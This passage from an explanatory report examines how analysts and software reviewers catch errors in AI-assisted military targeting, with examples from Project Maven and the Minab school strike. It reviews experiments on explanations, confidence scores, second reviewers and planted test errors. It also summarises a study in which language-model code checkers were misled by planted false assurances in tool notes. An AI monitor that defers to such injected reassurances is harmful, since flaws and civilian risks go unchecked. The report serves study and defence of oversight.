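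The outcomes missing from an analyst's records may exist in another unit's. If an auditor with access to both sets of records sent her the results, she might discover that most of her mistakes involved footage from one angle. An agency could test whether such feedback changes how analysts override recommendations by sending it to a randomly chosen half of them and comparing the two groups' later overrides.

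### Targeting was in decline before Maven

Military expertise can shrink for reasons unrelated to AI. Jack Shanahan, the former head of Project Maven, called targeting a moribund career field, according to The Decoder. He said it had declined over two decades while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs.

Maven's algorithms didn't reach their first bases until December 2017, so they can't have caused that shortage. Shanahan's account is one person's recollection and includes no staffing figures, but he was trying to hire these specialists at the time. The likely cause is lack of practice, since hunting a small number of militants gives staff little experience of keeping records on thousands of buildings in a country like Iran.

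This history makes it harder to measure how AI affects skill. A study that compared targeting staff in 2015 and 2026 might find a decline and attribute it to Maven, even though the problem began much earlier. A shortage of specialists may have encouraged the military to adopt the software. It would also have left fewer people able to notice the software's mistakes.

### What happens to the time saved

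Supporters argue that these tools take over routine work and leave analysts more time for hard questions. The Cipher Brief gives several examples. Software at the National Security Agency identifies speakers and translates more than 90 languages, so analysts can concentrate on the few relevant messages among the millions intercepted. A CIA platform called OSIRIS summarises public information and answers analysts' questions about it. No analyst could read all this material, so without software much of it would go unexamined.

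The article gives no figures for hours saved or for the quality of the resulting analysis. Its main figure is roughly 13,000 targets struck with AI support in 38 days of war with Iran, or about 340 a day. This measures speed and, like the SABLE SPEAR figures, doesn't show how often the software was right.

Medicine has better evidence that software can save time without lowering quality. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. AI cut the work of reading scans by 44%, and radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common in the AI group. The trial did not establish whether the radiologists spent the saved time on harder cases.

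Managers and commanders will largely decide how intelligence analysts use the time that AI tools save. An analyst who saves three hours on translation could use them to question an old assumption about a missile programme, or her unit could give her three more hours of intercepts. The extra intercepts are more likely in wartime. A former senior military official told Defense One that pressure to find targets grows as a conflict goes on. The same article, from March 2026, reported little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring how AI tools affected the people using them.

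## Which displays, procedures and training help people catch errors?

A useful safeguard makes an analyst reject more wrong advice without making her reject more correct advice. Many remedies only change how willing she is to agree. A persuasive display makes her accept more advice of both kinds, and a warning to be sceptical makes her reject more of both. The override formula shows that either change can raise the total number of errors, so a study can't show that a remedy works unless it reports both how often analysts reject wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice.

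### Explanations and confidence figures

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing how a model works helps people notice its mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some people saw only the model's estimate. Others also saw its formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom.

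Seeing a model's simple formula made people better at predicting its estimates, but no better at judging when to follow them. The researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, an unusual combination that made the formula's estimate of its price far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this estimate less than people who couldn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels.

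The researchers suspected that the extra detail had distracted people from the unusual number of bathrooms. In a later experiment they added text pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and the gap between the two groups almost disappeared. An analyst looking at the drilling rig might therefore gain more from a note that the classifier was trained on few vehicles with folded masts than from a display of its internal weights. But the researchers already knew which apartments were unusual, while software would have to detect unusual cases. If it put such notes on ordinary launchers, analysts might dismiss correct labels.

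Bansal, Wu and colleagues looked separately at cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020). Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the participants. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's answer with a confidence figure were right 89% of the time. When the screen also highlighted the words behind the answer, they were right 88% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

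The overall figure barely moved because the explanations had opposite effects in different cases. On the beer reviews and the test questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. People seem to have taken the explanations as reasons to agree. But on the book reviews, explanations improved people's accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Participants may have learned to discount the AI's arguments about books, because most of its mistakes there were easy to spot unaided and participants found out after every review whether they had been right.

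People liked some of the explanations more than their effect on accuracy justified. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw explanations written by a human expert rated the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence figure. But the expert's explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. A military that chose displays by asking analysts which they preferred could easily pick one that doesn't help them catch more errors.

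The confidence figure looks more promising. The classifier's raw scores were a poor guide to how often it was right, so the researchers first adjusted them using other reviews with known answers. After that, seven of its eight mistakes in each set of 50 reviews were in the half it was less confident about. An analyst could use such a figure to decide which answers to check first, though it would give her little warning of the eighth mistake. Everyone who had the AI's help also saw the figure, so the experiment can't show how much the figure itself contributed.

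Explanations are more useful when they make an answer easier to check. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) summarises a study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, which found that explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. A route drawn through a maze, for example, takes seconds to follow even if the maze takes minutes to solve. For the lorry, a heat map over the mast saves the analyst almost no work, but a link to the two frames that show the mast from the side might let her settle the question at once.

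Language models can supply reasons, citations and statements of confidence on request, but the evidence so far gives little reason to rely on any of them alone. In the used-car experiment described earlier, explanations in ordinary language did not help people reject wrong advice. A citation helps only if somebody compares it with the claim. Liu and Gao printed the cited line of code beside each claim and found no benefit, even when the line contradicted the claim, but the readers in their study were language models rather than people. Statements such as "90% sure" also need to be checked the way Bansal and colleagues checked their classifier's scores, by comparing many of them with what turned out to be true.

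### Judging before seeing the advice

A **cognitive forcing function** is a step that makes people think before they can accept advice, such as giving their own answer first. Liu and Gao report that Buçinca and colleagues found such steps reduce over-reliance.

One of the apartment experiments had a similar result. About 1,000 people estimated every price before learning they would get help. Those who then saw the model's formula corrected its large mistakes better than people who had seen the formula in the earlier experiments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people who made their own estimate first were more likely to notice the unusual apartments. But the experiments also differed in how much practice people got and in the order of the apartments, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison between randomly assigned groups.

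Wrong advice can still mislead people who have already made their own judgement. The pathology professionals studied by Rosbach and colleagues all made unaided estimates first, yet they sometimes gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. Those with more experience, or more confidence in their unaided estimates, relied on the AI less, while those who felt more confident when using the AI relied on it more. So if an analyst feels certain after reading the label, that is poor evidence that she has checked it.

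Judging first could also make people too attached to their own answers. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved only about 30% of the way from their own estimate towards the advice they received, although moving halfway would generally have been sensible if the advice was independent. Asking people for a first judgement may therefore lead them to reject more right advice as well as more wrong advice.

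It is hard to keep an analyst's judgment independent of the classifier's. Even if the software hides the classifier's yellow box and asks her what the vehicle is, she knows the frame is on her screen only because the classifier flagged something in it. Mixing in unflagged frames would hide this clue, and would sometimes reveal a launcher the classifier had missed. But if half the frames were unflagged, she would need about twice as long to get through the same number of flags. A unit could spare the time to do this for a sample, or for its most serious targets.

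A forced pause is less of a burden but gives the analyst no new evidence. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, more time did not help people reject wrong answers. A pause would probably help more if the original footage played during it.

### Accountability and a second reviewer

Making people accountable has had mixed results in experiments, and fear of blame can lead an analyst to override the software too often or too rarely. A unit could instead hold her responsible for recording the comparisons she made. She would then have a reason to check the footage whether or not she agreed with the software in the end.

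The benefit of adding a second reviewer depends on what happens when the two reviewers disagree. Suppose the software is right 90% of the time. Each reviewer alone would reject half of its wrong advice and 5% of its right advice, and their mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| One reviewer | 50% | 5% | 9.5% |
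| Two reviewers, and either can override | 75% | 9.75% | 11.3% |
| Two reviewers, and both must agree to override | 25% | 0.25% | 7.7% |
| Two reviewers, and either can demand a fresh look that settles the matter | 75% | 0% | 2.5% |

If either reviewer can override the software, the final decisions contain more errors than the software would have made alone. Requiring both to agree on an override gives fewer errors in total but lets through three-quarters of the wrong advice, which would be a poor trade-off if some of that advice led to strikes on schools. A fresh look does much better than either rule, but is needed in about 16 of every 100 cases. The real gain would be smaller because a fresh look doesn't settle every case.

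The reviewers' mistakes are also unlikely to be independent. A second analyst who sees the first analyst's signature, or looks at the same frame from the same angle, will often repeat the first one's error. In Skitka's flight simulator study, pairs did no better than individuals, though the co-pilots were busy with other tasks.

### Planting errors to measure the reviewers

A supervisor can estimate how often a unit's analysts reject wrong and right labels by adding old footage with known contents to their queue, some of it with a false label and some with a correct one. This works even if the unit never learns what most of the vehicles were.

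Measuring an analyst's catch rate precisely takes time because it requires many planted errors. If an analyst catches 12 of 20, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. If she catches 60 of 100, the range narrows to between 50% and 69%. A unit could pool the results of several analysts to get a precise estimate sooner, but the pooled rate wouldn't show how the analysts differ.

Planted errors can also distort what they measure. If one label in five is planted, analysts will become more suspicious than the real error rate warrants and start to reject good labels. If plants are rare, the supervisor may wait months for a useful estimate of how often analysts catch errors. The system must also withdraw every plant before it can reach a commander, who could otherwise act on a false launcher left in the targeting database.

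### Training on a system's failures

The best-known evidence for training comes from West Point, where cadets followed wrong advice less often than members of the public. Defense One reports that the academy had made "The Human and the Machine" its special academic theme for 2024–25, the year the researchers tested the cadets. But the researchers didn't randomly assign people to receive this education, and the cadets differed from the public in other ways, such as their skill at identifying aircraft, so the result doesn't prove that training caused the difference.

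Showing trainees a system's failures may help them catch errors, but it may also teach them to distrust everything the system produces. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed participants the unusual apartments last because earlier research had found that people trust a model less after seeing it make a mistake. In the nuclear crisis experiment described earlier, participants who had seen the AI fail badly were less likely to follow its wrong advice to launch, but the experiment could not show whether they would also have ignored a correct warning.

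Trainees probably need to learn which conditions make a system fail, as well as that it can fail. An instructor could show them twenty folded masts that a classifier mislabelled as launch rails, all filmed from above at dusk, mixed with real launchers that it labelled correctly. Ideally, trainees would become more suspicious of labels only on that kind of footage. Instructors would need to revise the lesson after each software update because the new version might fail under different conditions.

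The Pentagon has an unusually good chance to test such a course because Maven is growing quickly. Harper reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, said Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. At least half of the September users had therefore joined since January. The Pentagon could give the course to a randomly chosen half of the next units to join, then test both groups on planted labels, some correct and some wrong, immediately afterward and again six months later. If the course took two hours, giving it to all 100,000 users would take about 200,000 hours of staff time, so it is worth testing first.

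### Language models that check other software

A program that reviews another program's output can check far more reports than people can, but it may accept the first program's conclusions too readily, as people often do.

In October 2026 Liu and Gao published a test of this using language models that look for security flaws in computer code. They gave the models short pieces of real programs with a known flaw, along with the repaired versions. Each piece came with notes from a conventional analysis tool that Liu and Gao had built, and they replaced some of the true notes with false ones. A false assurance stated that a missing safety check was present, and a false alarm stated that an existing check was missing. The models could have refuted either by checking the code.

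False assurances misled the models much more than false alarms did. Compared with true notes about the same code, false assurances cut the share of flaws that one DeepSeek model found from 75% to 64%. For two other models, the share fell by 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the eleven model configurations, and they helped the DeepSeek model, which correctly cleared 79% of the repaired pieces after a false alarm, up from 67%. The alarm apparently prompted it to search for the supposedly missing check, which it found, whereas an assurance discouraged further searching.

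When its only task was to check the notes, the same model rejected 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. But it also rejected 45% of the true warnings. That is a serious fault in a checker, because in military use those warnings might be about civilians.

Liu and Gao then gave the model the results of this separate check before it made its final judgement. On new code, the model found 66% of flaws despite false assurances, up from 54%, and did no worse when the notes were true. Adding the check roughly doubled the number of requests to the model. For a model from Alibaba, the share of flaws found rose from 78% to 84%, which could be due to chance.

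Simply instructing the DeepSeek model to treat assurances as claims to verify at first looked even better, raising the share from 64% to 82%. On different code, the same instruction raised it only from 38% to 45%, which could also be due to chance. Liu and Gao had picked this instruction because it did best of several on the original code, so part of the first gain was probably luck. A military that tested five warning labels on one group of analysts and adopted the best performer would also risk overestimating how well that label works.

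Intelligence reports are harder to check than these pieces of code. A model can determine whether a line of code contains a safety check by reading it, but finding out whether a building is still a military base may take a new photograph. The uneven deference is still a reason to examine reassuring statements, such as "no civilian activity detected", at least as carefully as alarms. The database entry that described the Minab school as a military facility worked like a false assurance because it gave planners a reason to stop checking.

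### What changed in Maven after Minab

US Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike on the school, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building has a military or civilian use. The military also added more open-source intelligence and tightened its procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets before a strike.

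Open-source intelligence may matter most, because it can contradict the target database. Suppose 1,000 proposed targets include ten mistakes, six caused by old database entries and four by software that misread good evidence. A second program using the same database might catch three of the four misreadings, but it would miss all six errors from old entries. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of the sound targets, analysts would have to investigate about 53 warnings to find three real mistakes. Recent public maps could expose some of the six errors from old entries, but analysts would also have to investigate any false warnings from the maps.

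A second program is not an independent check if it relies on the same record as the first, even if it is a newer model or comes from a different supplier. The analyst has to know where each source got its claim, and whether that claim would have been different if the target database had been wrong.

When analysts catch an error, someone also has to correct it in the source database. Maven can't change outdated information in the military's authoritative databases, The Yeshiva World reports. An analyst who removed a school from one target list might therefore see it reappear on the next, or on a list from another system that used the same database.

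Somebody must also be required to respond to warnings. The New Arab reported that officials ignored repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence before the Minab strike. If so, they might have ignored additional warnings from software too. Conversely, analysts who are used to Maven flagging inconsistencies may take the absence of a flag as proof that somebody has checked the target.

Running such checks on every target also takes computing power secure enough for classified data. Harper reports that Mazol called computing power one of the Pentagon's biggest challenges. It is therefore important to know how many old records the new checks catch and how many valid targets they delay, but a list of upgrades doesn't show either number.

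### A procedure for one high-stakes report

In an invented case, a fusion tool proposes a farm as a rocket launch site. Its draft report cites an entry in the target database, a telephone signal, and drone footage of a supposed launcher entering the yard. The vehicle is actually a drilling rig. The farm can't move, so the unit has time for a full check. The times in the table are guesses for planning.

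| Step | Time | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An analyst watches the footage and writes down what she sees before the software shows its label | 10 minutes | Some support from civilian experiments, but it may also make people reject right advice |
| 2. The software shows its label, with the share of such labels that proved correct on similar roads at dusk | 2 minutes | Weak support, because people did well with adjusted confidence figures but no group had the AI's advice without them |
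| 3. She checks each claim against its original source, including the reassuring claims | 20 minutes | Some support, since a separate check clearly helped one language model and easier checks reduced people's over-reliance |
| 4. She gets a recent picture, or another source that doesn't depend on the target database | 15 minutes | No experimental support here, though old data contributed to the Minab strike |
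| 5. A second analyst repeats steps 1 and 3 without seeing her conclusion, and any disagreement leads to a fresh look | 30 minutes | Supported by arithmetic only, and pairs did no better in a flight simulator |
| 6. A named officer answers any objection in writing and corrects the database | 10 minutes | No experimental support here, though an unanswered note preceded the Minab strike |
| 7. The unit records what the site turned out to be and tells both analysts | 3 minutes | Weak support, since feedback combined with payment helped people reject a chatbot's wrong answers |

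At step 1 the analyst might write "lorry with a long steel frame, possibly a drill", which would give her a reason to look again when the word "launcher" appears. If she also mistakes the mast for launch rails, step 3 gives her another chance to catch the error. She might find that the database entry is eight years old, and that somebody linked the telephone to the farm only because the database already called it a launch site. The draft would then have one piece of footage to support it instead of three sources. A picture from the side would show the drill, and the officer would correct the database so that the next tool did not propose the farm again.

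Steps that help separately may help less when combined. Liu and Gao tried different methods on a development set of code and measured the share of flaws the DeepSeek model found despite false assurances. A separate check raised that share by 13 percentage points, and having the model judge the code before it saw the notes raised it by five, but doing both raised it by only six. A unit that adopts the whole procedure should therefore test it with planted errors and drop any step that takes time without catching more of them.

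The procedure takes 90 minutes of staff time. Applying it to all 13,000 targets that US forces struck in 38 days of war with Iran would have taken 19,500 hours, the work of about 64 people on eight-hour shifts every day. That is very few compared with Maven's 100,000 users, but these people would need to be able to tell a launcher from a drilling rig, and targeting specialists were already scarce in 2017. For buildings, they could do most of the work months before a war and get a new picture shortly before the strike. If the target is a moving lorry and the analyst has only a few minutes, she should probably send the drone round for a view from the side, because that picture could expose a mistake in the classifier's output, the database or her own judgement.
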